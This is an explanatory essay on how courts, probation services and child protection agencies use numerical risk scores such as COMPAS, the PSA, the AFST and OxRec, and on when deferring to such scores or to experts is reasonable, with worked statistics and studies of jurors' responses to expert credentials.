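# Expert Deference and the Perceived Objectivity of Numerical Scores in Courts and Social Services

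## What is a risk score, and what does it mean to defer to one?

A risk score is a number or category that a fixed rule produces from data about a person, and it estimates the chance of a future event such as rearrest. Judges, probation officers and child protection workers see these scores shortly before they decide whether to release a defendant, what supervision to advise for an offender, or whether to investigate a family. Formally, the scores are only advisory, and the official makes the decision. Researchers disagree about how far this is true in practice, partly because they use words like "follow" and "agree" loosely.

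Four tools recur in the research. COMPAS, a commercial assessment first developed by the American company Northpointe in 1998, estimates the risk of reoffending for courts, prisons and probation services. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) gives child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a score from 1 to 20 when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect. OxRec, built by researchers at Oxford University, estimates the risk of reoffending for the Dutch probation service. The tools differ a good deal, and RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) criticizes how often such systems are discussed and governed as if they were one technology.

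### From past cases to a percentage

OxRec is the easiest of the four to follow from start to finish because its developers published the formula and the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security then examined it in detail. The inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), covers an investigation that ran from January to October 2025.

The developers started with the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. They chose to predict any new offence and a new violent offence, each within one year and within two. They then used Cox regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each recorded trait was associated with reoffending and to give each trait a weight. The Dutch version uses thirteen traits, including age, sex, time in detention, earlier violent convictions, work, income, neighbourhood,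 and misuse of alcohol or drugs. For violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. A formula turns the total into a percentage.

In a Cox model, the chance of reoffending by a given date is 1 − S^exp(total), where S is the share of people with a total of zero who have not reoffended by then. Adding a weight to the total therefore multiplies the rate of reoffending. For example, a man who does not misuse drugs might have a predicted 8% chance of a violent offence. If the officer ticks drug misuse, his rate rises by a factor of about 1.5 (e to the power 0.4117) and his chance rises to roughly 12%. A woman who otherwise shares his original answers has a predicted chance of about 2%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but they show how much one answer can change the prediction.

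The PSA uses whole points, which an official can add up on paper. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that the points reflect how strongly each factor relates to the outcome. For example, a 22-year-old man might have a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. On the *PSA Scoring Grids* of NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, he gets 4 of a possible 7 points for the risk of missing court: 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. He gets 7 points on the separate count for a new arrest, which also includes his age. Software converts each total to a scale from 1 to 6. A third count, for a new violent arrest, produces only a flag or no flag.

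COMPAS also has weights, and they can produce results that surprise its users. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes a hypothetical man of 51 with five earlier arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences. He is placed in the third-lowest of ten bands for violent reoffending because he is old by the standards of the criminal justice system and was 33 at his first arrest. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would be in the eighth. The bands, or deciles, are ranks within a comparison group, not percentages. A 4 means that about 60% of the group look riskier and 30% less risky, so "high risk" on COMPAS does not mean the same thing as "high risk" on OxRec.

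Somebody also has to choose which outcome to predict, and the choice affects what the number means. In *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) describes the AFST as a prediction that a child will later enter foster care. On its current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county refers to the likelihood of harm within two years. The agency and the courts decide whether a child enters foster care, whereas a child can be harmed without any official learning of it. Arrest, which the PSA predicts, has a similar weakness because it depends on what the police notice and do as well as on what the person does.

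### Ranking people and getting the percentages right

The AUC ("area under the curve") measures one aspect of a score's quality, how well it ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose five people have scores of 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and those with 60% and 30% go on to reoffend. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ranking by coin toss would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

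Calibration is the match between predicted chances and actual frequencies. Of 100 people with a score of 20%, about 20 should reoffend; if only 10 do, the tool has overstated that group's risk. A tool can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Halving all five scores in the example above leaves the AUC at 0.83 because the order has not changed, but the original and halved percentages cannot both be right. A tool that gives everyone the average rate is perfectly calibrated on the whole group but cannot distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

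Something like this happened to OxRec when it moved countries. According to the *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* report, its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 when the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, and the Swedish weights greatly overstated Dutch reoffending. The developers responded by multiplying everyone's prediction by the same factor. That brought the average into line and could do nothing for the ranking. (The inspectorate also found that the Dutch software had miscalculated the score ever since 2018.)

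What counts as a good AUC depends partly on who is judging. The inspectorate calls 0.6 to 0.7 "limited" and 0.7 to 0.8 "reasonable". Northpointe, in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, calls 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate" and 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong". Actual frequencies are more informative. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, checked the version of COMPAS that the state's probation officers use and found an AUC of 0.71. The rearrest rate rose steadily from 9.1% in the lowest decile to 64.1% in the highest, and the expected rates were close to the actual ones. Of the people labelled low risk, 16.9% were rearrested, compared with 32.7% of those labelled medium risk and 53.8% of those labelled high risk.

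The New York score separates people by risk, and by a wide margin, but about 46 of every 100 people labeled "high" had no new arrest during the study. Northpointe tells practitioners that its scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual". A tool's accuracy can also vary with the outcome it predicts and the group it is used on. In *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), Policy Research Associates found that the PSA predicted new arrests in that county fairly well and missed court dates poorly, and that both scales worked better for white people than for Native Americans.

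### Cut-offs, recommendations and the person who decides

Officials seldom work with the bare percentage. People are first sorted into groups by cut-offs, the scores at which a label changes. OxRec labels the chance of any new offence "low" below 30%, "medium" from 30% to 50% and "high" above that. For violent offences, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. The inspectorate gives a fictitious printout for a person with a 36% chance of any new offence within two years, labelled "medium", and a 7% chance of a violent one, labelled "low". In the earlier example, a single answer raised the man's chance from 8% to 12%, which would have moved him past the 10% cut-off from "low" to "medium".

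Labeling a score is a separate step that people can add or leave out. The standard PSA gives only scores on scales of 1 to 6, but Kentucky requires risk levels, so one of the researchers designed a version with low, moderate and high levels (Stanford Law School factsheet, 2019).

A recommendation goes a step further than a score by attaching an action to it, and data about past defendants cannot settle what that action should be. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports the PSA's users, explains in *How the PSA Works* that each jurisdiction must write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. In an example from Fresno County, California, a person who scores 1 for missing court and 2 for new arrest gets "release on recognizance", meaning release on a promise to return, while a person who scores 5 and 6 gets supervision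 by pretrial services. A stricter county could set harsher conditions for the same scores. With the AFST, the default for the highest scores is that staff investigate the report, which child protection agencies call screening in. OxRec does not attach an action to its score, and the officer writes the advice.

Risk assessment tools differ in who reads the score and when, as well as in how they calculate it. For the PSA, staff look up the nine factors in local databases and software calculates the scores. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand and requires the report to list the result for every factor alongside the scores, so a judge deciding on release can at least see what went into them. In Allegheny County, the call screener and the supervisor read the score when choosing between an investigation and something less intrusive. COMPAS is used at several stages. Defendants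 in Broward County, Florida, answer its questionnaire when they enter jail, as the news organisation ProPublica describes in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Elsewhere, probation officers use it to plan supervision, and judges have had its scores available at sentencing.

Dutch probation officers gather information about work, housing and attitude, enter it into OxRec and see the result. The software immediately prompts them for their own verdict. The percentage and label go automatically into the report for the prosecutor and the court. The judge therefore reads two assessments of the same person, the score and the officer's verdict, and might take the second as confirmation of the first, even though the officer saw the score before writing the verdict.

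### Deference, agreement and influence

Deferring to a source means giving its verdict weight because of who or what the source is, without assessing the reasons for the verdict. Suppose an officer leans towards "low" and then sees "medium" on the screen. If she rereads the file and changes her mind because she finds a conviction she had overlooked, she has not deferred to the score. But she would be deferring if she changed her mind because she thought the instrument was scientific and probably more accurate than she was. Deference can also be partial. Some of the five Dutch officers whom the inspectorate interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, and that it could decide doubtful cases. The software does not show officers the weights, so they can do little to assess the reasons for a score even if they want to.

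Deferring to a prediction is also different from complying with a policy. A judge may find a score of 5 plausible but reject the condition the county attaches to it, or doubt the score but impose the condition because local rules recommend it. Departing from either the score or its recommendation counts as an override. In its guide, Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS for good reason in about 10% of cases and asks them to record the reason.

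The figure agencies most often have, the agreement rate, shows none of this. It is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the score. In 2023 and 2024, Dutch officers' verdicts matched OxRec in 78% of cases. Agreement can be that high even if officers don't defer to the instrument, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an official and a risk score each rate 30 of 100 people as high risk, independently of each other. By chance alone, both ratings will be "high" for 9 people (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) and "not high" for 49 (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so they will agree in 58% of cases even if the score has no influence on the official. In practice the two ratings are never independent, because both are based on the same criminal record. Suppose this shared evidence leads the official, who has not seen the score, to choose 20 of the 30 people it rates as high risk, plus 10 others. Both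 ratings are then "high" for 20 people and "not high" for 60, so agreement rises to 80%, still without any influence from the score.

OxRec has three labels and this example has two, so chance alone would produce less agreement with OxRec, one in three if people were spread evenly across the labels. But the officers and OxRec use much of the same evidence, especially criminal history. The inspectorate rightly concludes that nobody can tell from the 78% whether officers would have judged differently without the tool.

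Low agreement is no easier to interpret. Allegheny County DHS reports in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in 61% of the referrals that the tool had flagged for screening in and overrode it in the other 39%. This override rate does not establish that staff were independent of the tool, because that depends on how many of these families they would have investigated without the flag. If they would have investigated only 40%, the flag changed the outcome for at least 21 in every 100. If they would have investigated 61% anyway, the flag may have had no effect. The 61% figure also covers only flagged referrals, so it should not be ranked against the Dutch figure, which covers every case.

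A score's influence is the difference between what officials decide with it and what they would have decided without it. That difference matters more than the tool's quality alone. Alex Chohlas-Wood, of the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, writes in a report for the Brookings Institution that an inaccurate tool is little cause for concern if judges ignore it, while a perfectly fair one may do harm if judges use it selectively to justify harsher treatment of some communities. The total number of people labeled high risk can hide a score's influence. If an official would have labeled 30 of 100 people high risk without the score, and the score leads her to add ten people to that group and remove ten others, the total is still 30, but the decisions for twenty people have changed.

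To show that a score influenced an official, researchers need to compare her decision with the one she would have made without the score. They can't observe that second decision once she has seen the score, so they have to approximate it. One way is to have officials record a decision before they see the score and another afterward. This catches individual changes of mind, but knowing that a score is coming may alter how officials think. Comparing decisions from before and after a tool's introduction is cheaper, but it mixes the score's effect with the effects of whatever else changed at the time. APPR itself attributes better pretrial results to the PSA only "in combination with other pretrial improvements". Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without a score removes that problem, although comparing the two groups' totals can still miss changes that cancel out.

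## When is it reasonable to defer to an expert or a score?

A score can make decisions better or worse, depending partly on whether officials have good reason to defer to it. Philosophers have asked how someone who cannot check an expert's reasons can be justified in accepting the expert's verdict. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

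### The case for deferring to experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that the common ideal of making up one's own mind leads to worse beliefs. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer but have never read the studies. They have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it, and Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the belief rational, even if they could never do the research or understand it. A person who insisted on checking everything would have time to check very little, and the rest of her beliefs would be crude and untested. Scientists also rely on work they haven't checked. Hardwig cites a particle physics paper with 99 authors, and on a paper like that, many authors do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

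He concludes from this that a layperson may raise objections, but only the expert is competent to judge them, so she may have to drop an objection that still seems good to her. He thinks she can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree, he says she should suspend judgement or, if she has to choose, admit that her choice has no rational basis.

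Officials who use risk scores are in a somewhat different position from a patient deferring to her doctor. The patient can raise an objection and get an answer, but a probation officer who doubts an OxRec percentage can't question the software. The officer also has professional training and a case file, so she has to weigh her own expertise against the developers'. Hardwig's argument doesn't establish which is greater.

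### Checking an expert from the outside

Deference can be based on evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments they give, the number of other experts who agree with them, other people's assessments of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't judge the technical premises of an argument, but she can notice when one expert answers every point and the other does not. Goldman warns that a well-coached witness may also do well on this test. An expert's interests are often easier to discover. In a study he cites of research on new cancer drugs, 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, has an interest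 in how people read its AUCs, and its labels for them are more favourable than the Dutch inspectorate's.

Track records may be the best evidence of the five. Laypeople who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. Few people can predict a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. Risk scores can be checked this way because each one is a prediction about a fixed period. An agency can wait two years and count the new offences on record. It can do the same for its own officers only if it has asked them to write their predictions down.

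Agreement between experts is harder to use, and Goldman gives a short proof of why. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. By Bayes' rule, the weight of their joint opinion is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

The second fraction measures how much evidence Y's agreement adds. If Y agrees with X equally often whether X is right or wrong, the fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds none, however competent Y is.

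A Dutch judge who reads an OxRec score followed by the officer's verdict has this problem. If officers agree with 80% of "high" scores whether or not the person later reoffends, their agreement should not change the judge's estimate. If they agree with 80% of correct "high" scores and 60% of mistaken ones, the fraction is 4/3, and the judge should raise a 40% estimate of reoffending to 47%. The judge has no way of knowing which case is closer to the truth.

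Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use tests like Goldman's, because applying them well also takes expertise. An officer may know OxRec's AUC but not whether it is good enough. This is less of a problem for an agency, which can hire a statistician. The officer's trust then follows Hardwig's pattern with an added step, since she has reasons to believe that her agency has reasons to believe in the score. Her trust is only as well founded as the agency's checking, which can fail, as it did when Dutch software miscalculated OxRec for years.

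### Adopting an expert's probability

When the expert gives a probability, philosophers have a precise rule for full deference, the expert principle:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

Someone who learns only that a good forecaster gives rain a 70% chance should also give it a 70% chance. Similarly, an official who knows nothing about a person except a well-calibrated score can adopt the score's percentage.

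The principle fails when the expert is badly calibrated. For example, a Dutch officer should not have adopted the percentages that OxRec's original Swedish weights produced. A miscalibrated score, or a rank such as a COMPAS decile, can still be useful to someone who knows how often the predicted outcome actually occurs at each score or rank.

Deference also fails when the person deferring knows something that the expert does not. For example, someone standing in the rain should not stick to a forecaster's 70% chance of rain. The philosopher Ned Hall separates experts who have more information from experts who are better at interpreting it. A risk score is mostly of the second kind, since it uses fewer facts than the official has but weights them more consistently. The sensible way to defer to such an expert is to ask what probability she would give if she also knew the extra fact. An official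 can ask a colleague that, but most tools provide no way to enter a fact that the developers left out.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to any application of group frequencies to individuals. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that the figure isn't a fixed property of the boy. Someone who knows only that he is a delinquent from a broken home should put his chance of reoffending at 80%, but someone who knows more may reasonably expect something else.

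The philosopher Linda Zagzebski asks for more than the expert principle does. She holds that once a person has good grounds for treating someone as an authority, the authority's verdict replaces the person's own reasons rather than being added to them. She argues that mixing in one's own reasons leads to more mistakes. If an authority is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and an official is right about 60%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 44 of every 100 cases, and the authority will be right in 32 of those. The official will be right in the other 12, but unless she can tell which ones they are, she will make the fewest mistakes by always deferring.

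But the same numbers show that the official loses information if she replaces her own reasons altogether with the authority's. When the two agree, the authority is right 86% of the time (48 cases out of 56), and when they disagree, 73%. She should side with the authority in both cases, but with less confidence when her own opinion differs. Her confidence matters when a decision depends on whether a risk is above a cut-off.

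The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions as evidence alongside everything else they know. Defenders of Zagzebski can reply that an authority loses its standing when it shows signs of incompetence or bad faith, but sometimes the only sign is an implausible verdict. A Dutch officer who had put aside her own view of a client would have been unlikely to suspect that the software was miscalculating his score.

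### Formulas against professionals

Whether an official should defer also depends on who predicts better. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals with statistical rules, and in every one the rule did as well or better. Researchers call a professional's prediction clinical and a rule's prediction actuarial. The terms describe the method of combining information, whatever its source, so a formula that uses a psychiatrist's ratings is still actuarial.

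Meehl also held that, for a fair comparison, both sides should have the same data and researchers should check that the rule does not merely fit the quirks of one sample, usually by testing it on new cases. He restated the case with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Science* in 1989. Their 1993 paper, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, reported close to 140 studies, with very few exceptions to the pattern.

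One example comes from parole in Pennsylvania. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers met 1,035 prisoners and rated, among other things, their risk of future crime. The parole board made final decisions in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of the people it released failed on parole within a year. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted who failed. The largest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only three facts that the interviewers also knew (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22.

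A correlation of 0.22 is still weak. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the interviewers, since nobody could observe how the people they kept in prison would have behaved if released. Even so, the board deferred almost completely to experts whose ratings barely predicted who would fail.

A study of Hodgkin's disease, which was untreatable at the time, suggests why professionals do worse than such simple rules. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings barely predicted how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings had modest success. The pathologists had noticed useful information on the slides but could not combine it well. Dawes and colleagues also describe research that divides professional judgement into random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce,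 and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. Only the weighted-sum part was related to the outcomes.

William Grove and colleagues (2000) conducted a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The average advantage is modest, and in many studies the two were about equal. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout propose a "Golden Rule" for such predictions, which holds that statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts given the same evidence, and typically more so.

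Officials usually have more evidence than a formula uses, however. A judge can read the whole file and question the defendant. When a formula still predicts better than someone with extra information, as in the parole study, the result is clear. Dawes and colleagues point out that when the professional predicts better, adding the extra facts to the formula might have helped just as much. For example, doctors who had examined their patients predicted better than one intensive care formula, but a later version of that formula outperformed such judgements.

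### Laypeople and judges against algorithms

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had no expertise. They recruited participants online and gave them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, including age, sex and criminal history. Participants predicted who would reoffend within two years and were right about 62% of the time on average. The majority verdict of a group was right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The experiment therefore weakened the claim that COMPAS is especially good at prediction, but it gave no reason to prefer people to formulas.

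Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. The algorithms did better than people on three other data sets, and also when both had more facts about each person. The gap was widest when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Dressel and Farid had given their participants this feedback, which judges do not get. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the feedback probably explains why the laypeople did so well. Participants in these experiments also see only relevant facts in a tidy format, whereas a judge has to pick them out of police reports and victims' statements.

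Comparisons with real judges are harder because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg's team found judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people whose charge was minor. In simulations, the team's algorithm cut either crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

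But that algorithm was a machine-learning model, and most courts use simpler tools. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working without them. The recommendations misclassified more people than the judges did and called for cash bail needlessly often. This harshness may come partly from the policy that turns scores into recommendations. Although formulas have a good record in general, a particular tool may not do better than a particular court.

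### Adding a fact to a score

An official who knows a relevant fact that the score doesn't include should use both the fact and the score. For example, a man with a score of 40% may have just moved away from the friends with whom he committed all his earlier offences. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the share of reoffenders for whom the fact is true divided by the share of non-reoffenders for whom it is true. If the fact is half as common among reoffenders as among non-reoffenders, the ratio is 0.5.

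Bayes' rule works with odds. A 40% chance means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.333, which is a chance of 25% (0.333 divided by 1.333). The same result appears if one counts 100 people who all have a score of 40%:

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Chance of reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact is true | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| Fact is not true | 28 | 24 | 54% |
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 40% |

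The second row is easy to forget. If the fact lowers the chance for people who have it, its absence must raise the chance for those who don't. An official who lowers the estimate for people who have made a fresh start but leaves everyone else at 40% will underestimate the risk for everyone else.

The calculation goes wrong if the score already includes the fact. Suppose the official wants to adjust for the man's job, which OxRec already counts, and that having a job halves the odds in the formula. His score would have been about 57% without the job, and the formula has already lowered it to 40%. If the official halves the odds again, she counts the job twice and arrives at 25%, although 40 of every 100 people like him will reoffend. Officers who enter the answers themselves know which facts OxRec uses, but a judge who sees only the percentage may not.

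Many facts partly overlap with a score. A supportive family may not be on the list of traits, but people who have one may also be more likely to have work and an income, which are on the list. The right ratio is therefore the one among people with the same score. If it is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the man's chance falls only from 40% to 35%. Officials rarely have figures like these and must guess, and it is easy to overestimate the effect of a vivid fact.

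### Broken legs and ordinary exceptions

Meehl gave an example of a fact that should override a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who learns this should abandon the prediction, even though broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, because the injury is easy to verify and its effect is almost certain. A judge would have a broken-leg case if a defendant with a high score for violence had since been paralysed in an accident.

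Officials seldom learn a fact decisive enough to justify overriding a formula. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings researchers had tested by 1993, people who saw a formula's answer and could change it did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants guessed which of two baseball players had won an award, knowing that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have scored higher by always following the rule.

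An official can be good at spotting a rule's mistakes and still lower its accuracy, because reversing a yes-or-no answer helps only when the rule is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 70 of 100 such cases. The official reverses it in four broken-leg cases and is right each time, which raises the total to 74. She then reverses it in 20 more cases on weaker grounds. The rule was wrong in 7 of these 20 (35%), compared with 27% of all the cases left after the first four, so she chose better than chance. But she also changed 13 right answers to wrong ones, so the total falls to 68, below the 70 the rule would have gotten right without her.

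Smaller adjustments do not have to meet that standard. Lowering the estimated chance from 40% to 25% on good evidence improves the estimate even if the decision stays the same. Some overrides reflect algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it predicts better than people do) rather than an attempt to find an exception. But some judges do seem to improve on algorithmic recommendations when they depart from them, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

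### When deference to a score is reasonable

An official has good reason to defer to a score if it has proved accurate for people like those she deals with, and more accurate than she is. There is some evidence of how accurate scores are, but it is patchy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one systematic review in which the AUCs of six pretrial tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and another in which the AUCs of sentencing tools ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies. Very few such studies report calibration, so officials often can't tell whether a predicted percentage matches the actual rate. There is even less evidence on whether scores are more accurate than officials, because agencies seldom record what their staff would have predicted unaided. An official may still have reason to defer to a score with a mediocre AUC, since her own predictions may be worse.

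The score must also measure something relevant to the official's decision. A good prediction of rearrest can help a judge decide whether to release a defendant before trial, when some American laws allow her to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. At sentencing, she must also decide what punishment the person deserves, which she cannot infer from his chance of rearrest. The prediction is also of limited help to a probation officer assigning people to a treatment programme, because the person most likely to reoffend may not be the one it would help most.

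Finally, an official should defer only partly when she has relevant information that the score lacks. But she receives that information mixed with noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of things that a judge can see and an algorithm cannot, but at the same hearing the defendant's demeanour or her own tiredness may also affect her judgment. She has good reason to adjust the estimate for a fact that she can verify, that is missing from the score and that is clearly connected with the outcome. A general impression from an interview is a much weaker reason, given how poorly the Pennsylvania interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail on parole.

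## Why does a label of expertise persuade people?

A juror may believe an expert because the argument is convincing or because the expert is a professor at a famous university. To separate the two, psychologists give all participants the same message but tell them different things about its source.

### Two routes to persuasion

Most of this research relies on two closely related theories from the 1980s, one by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo and the other by Shelly Chaiken. Both distinguish between examining a message and taking a shortcut. People who examine the message (Petty and Cacioppo's "central route") respond to the quality of its arguments, while people who take the shortcut (their "peripheral route") respond to cues such as the speaker's credentials, the speaker's looks or the number of arguments. People tend to take the shortcut when they can't examine the arguments or don't care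 enough to.

In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague tested how having a personal stake in an issue changes the influence of an expert source. Participants considered a proposal to make students take comprehensive exams in their final year. Some were told that the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education had prepared it, and others that a high-school class had. Participants with little stake in the exams found the commission's version much more persuasive. For those with a larger stake, the quality of the arguments mattered and the source made no difference.

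In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) describe two experiments on people's ability to examine a message. In one, the audience relied on the source's apparent expertise when the message was complex and on the content when it was simple. In the other, people relied more on shortcuts when they were under time pressure. An official who reads a risk score probably cares about getting the decision right, but she may have only a few minutes and no way to examine the formula, so both theories predict that she will rely on cues.

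### When jurors cannot follow the testimony

Cooper and his colleagues tested this prediction with 54 adults from the Princeton, New Jersey, area who acted as jurors. The jurors watched an hour-long video of a civil case in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His employer admitted that he had been exposed to PCBs, so the verdict depended on whether they had caused his cancer, and two professors disagreed about that.

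The versions of the video differed only in the worker's expert. In some he had degrees from prestigious universities, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a journal. In others he had studied at obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and published much less. He also testified either in plain words, saying, for example, that PCBs caused liver disease in animals, or in technical terms such as "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that both versions of the testimony conveyed the same information.

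| Testimony | Credentials | Jurors | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Moderate | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Simple | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Simple | Moderate | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials raised the jurors' estimate from 49% to 96% when the testimony was complex, but had no statistically reliable effect when it was simple. That rise multiplies the odds by about 25, so the jurors treated better credentials as extremely strong evidence. Goldman would allow them to consider credentials, but the employer's expert always had strong ones too. When two equally distinguished experts disagree, a juror who cannot follow either of them should be unsure, but these jurors were nearly certain.

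The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It reports that the difference between 91% and 64% is highly significant (p = 0.001), but those percentages represent about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. If credentials had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five (p = 0.18 on a two-sided Fisher's exact test). The researchers also assigned versions of the video to 19 small groups of jurors who watched together, so there were fewer than 54 independent observations. The estimates of the chance that PCBs caused the illness show a clearer effect, but this is still one small experiment.

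The researchers were surprised to find that the distinguished expert was more persuasive when he used jargon than when he spoke plainly. They suggest that jargon and an impressive CV may reinforce each other as cues, or that plain language disappoints people who expect a great scientist to be hard to follow.

Cues can also count against an expert. *The “Hired Gun” Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments in which mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who testified often and for high fees. Again, the effect was most likely when the testimony was complex. People who can't judge the content seem to give more weight to whatever they know about the source, favourable or not. Goldman argues that it is sensible to consider an expert's financial interest. A witness has to answer questions about fees in front of the jury, but a judge who reads a COMPAS score may never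 think about the company that sells it.

### Experience and scientific testing

Jurors can understand the claim that two fingerprints match, but they cannot see how often examiners get it wrong. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* summarizes two experiments by Jonathan Koehler and colleagues (2016) on what jurors rely on instead. The researchers varied whether anyone had scientifically tested the examiner's method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was.

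In the first experiment, people online read a summary of about 700 words of either a sexual assault case with a bite mark or an attempted murder case with a fingerprint. They thought the evidence was stronger if scientists had tested the method, but the testing did not affect their views on guilt. The examiner's experience affected both their views on guilt and how strong they thought the evidence was.

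The second experiment was more realistic. According to the project's final report, *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016), 318 people took part in person, nearly all of them recruited from jurors whom a court in Phoenix, Arizona, had excused from service. They watched a trial video of 35 to 40 minutes and then deliberated in groups of six to eight. The examiner's experience still made the evidence seem stronger, but scientific testing had no overall effect, so the one encouraging result from the online experiment did not replicate. Technology made no difference in either experiment.

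Koehler and colleagues suggest that jurors may consider fingerprint comparison reliable as long as the right person does it. Research on expertise finds that experience predicts accuracy poorly, so it is a weak basis for judging whether an examiner is the right person. Experience is also easy to mistake for a track record, but an examiner can work on thousands of cases without ever learning which of her matches were wrong. The experiments cannot show which part of the examiner's background impressed jurors, because the researchers varied training, casework and court appearances together.

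The effect on verdicts was less clear than the effect on opinions of the evidence, so a label can raise people's opinion of a source without changing what they do. Schweitzer reports that the in-person jurors' verdicts depended mainly on how strong they found the forensic evidence, and that the examiner's experience did not directly influence those verdicts. Parrott and colleagues found a similar gap when they varied how much a forensic expert appeared to know. The differences were statistically significant but of little practical use for predicting mock jurors' decisions.

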